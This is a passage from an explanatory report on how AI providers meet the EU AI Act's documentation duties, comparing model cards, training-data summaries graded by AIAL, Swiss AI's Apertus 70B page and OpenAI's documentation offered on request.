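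The low number of mentions is only weak evidence of non-compliance. Many models on the site are probably too specialised, or too lightly modified, to create any duty under Article 53, and many general-purpose ones may qualify for the open-source exemption. A card can also contain most of the form's facts without naming the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that a mention doesn't prove compliance, nor does the lack of one prove a breach. They still consider the current documentation insufficient and want platforms to provide templates and automated checks.

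A common template would make cards much easier to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names across 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 headings. The form's fixed field names would remove this problem, but only if developers published their answers in the form's layout.

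More than 90% of the 100 cards included evaluation metrics, which the final form has no field for. About 65% included safety evaluations, often with little detail. Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models, but they used a framework based partly on Annex IV, the Act's list for high-risk systems, so their scores do not measure how much of the form a provider has answered.

### A document that providers must publish

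Like the form, the public summary of training data has an official template, but providers must publish the summary. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website by AIAL, a research group in Dublin, lists 80 summaries that the group had found by 2 December 2026. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which AIAL could not find one. In August, the numbers were 39 and 20, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

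Published summaries can still lack detail. AIAL has graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Mistral scored above C+ on either. As of August, AIAL had found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled, although the template has a place for them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it used them for the model in question. AIAL devised the grading method itself, and its list of missing summaries is preliminary.

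Similar vagueness could easily occur on the form, which has more free text and no public readers to complain about it.

Summaries were also hard to find, and AIAL came across some by accident. It was often unclear which models a summary covered. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though one document might be enough if both came from the same base model.

The results depend on what researchers measure, because a company can describe a model's design, licence and uses well and still reveal very little about its data. Microsoft's Phi-4 came joint third in the MÖVE matrix with 31 points, but AIAL gave its training summary a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models also scored 31 in the matrix, but AIAL could not find a training summary for them.

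### The public answers for Apertus

No public example of a completed form has been confirmed as of early December 2026. Mistral, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Anthropic or another signatory may have posted one that has not been found, since such documents can be hard to find, as with the training summaries. The open-model developer Swiss AI may also have posted one, since its page for the language model Apertus 70B has a heading for EU AI Act transparency documentation and the Code of Practice.

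Apertus scored highest in the MÖVE matrix, with 38 out of 42, and its developers designed it with the Act in mind. This makes it a good test of how far ordinary public documentation can replace the form. The table compares some of the form's fields with the main text of Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*.

| Field | Answer on the model page | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decoder-only transformer with a named activation function | More specific than the form's example |
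| Number of parameters | 70 billion | May be rounded to one significant figure; the form needs two |
| Maximum input and output | 65,536 tokens of context | Exact, but not separate limits |
| Required software | Version 4.56.0 or later of the Transformers library | Exact |
| Training process | Main stages and methods, in a few sentences | Far below the recommended 400 words, but a technical report has more |
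| Number of data points | 15 trillion tokens for pre-training | Precise enough for training data; no testing or validation figures |
| Training time | 4,096 chips, with no number of days | Incomplete |
| Training compute | No figure | Readers can estimate it |
| Training energy | No figure | Blank, without an "N/A" or a reason |
| Types of AI system | No list | Blank |

The Commission's formula gives about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Because Apertus is also an open model, Swiss AI probably doesn't have to provide the documentation that the form covers, so it may be going beyond its legal duty.

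The page also contains evaluation results, which the form would not have required. Apertus 70B averaged 67.5% on six general benchmarks, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Its scores ranged from 45.3% on XNLI, a test of understanding in several languages, to 81.9% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. A firm comparing the two models would learn more about their abilities from these figures than from a completed form.

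In its later training summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) entered "N/A" under model dependencies, which is the form's answer for an original model. The summary covers four models, two with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. The two sizes would probably need separate forms, since developers usually train different sizes in separate runs.

### OpenAI's documentation on request

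Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI promises customers and developers "model documentation, system cards, safety information, usage policies" and guidance on checking where content came from. A system card is a public report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, so it covers much of what the form leaves out.

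OpenAI directs customers to an online contact form to request the "relevant EU AI Act model documentation". This fits Measure 1.2 of the Code better than it fits the header of the *Model Documentation Form*, which calls for proactive supply.

OpenAI's statements show that it has prepared documentation for customers, but not whether it uses the Commission's template, how precise its answers are or whether it enters "N/A" for energy. The AI Office may already have a fuller version, but the confidentiality rules would normally keep any trade secrets in it from the public and may also prevent customers from publishing their copies.
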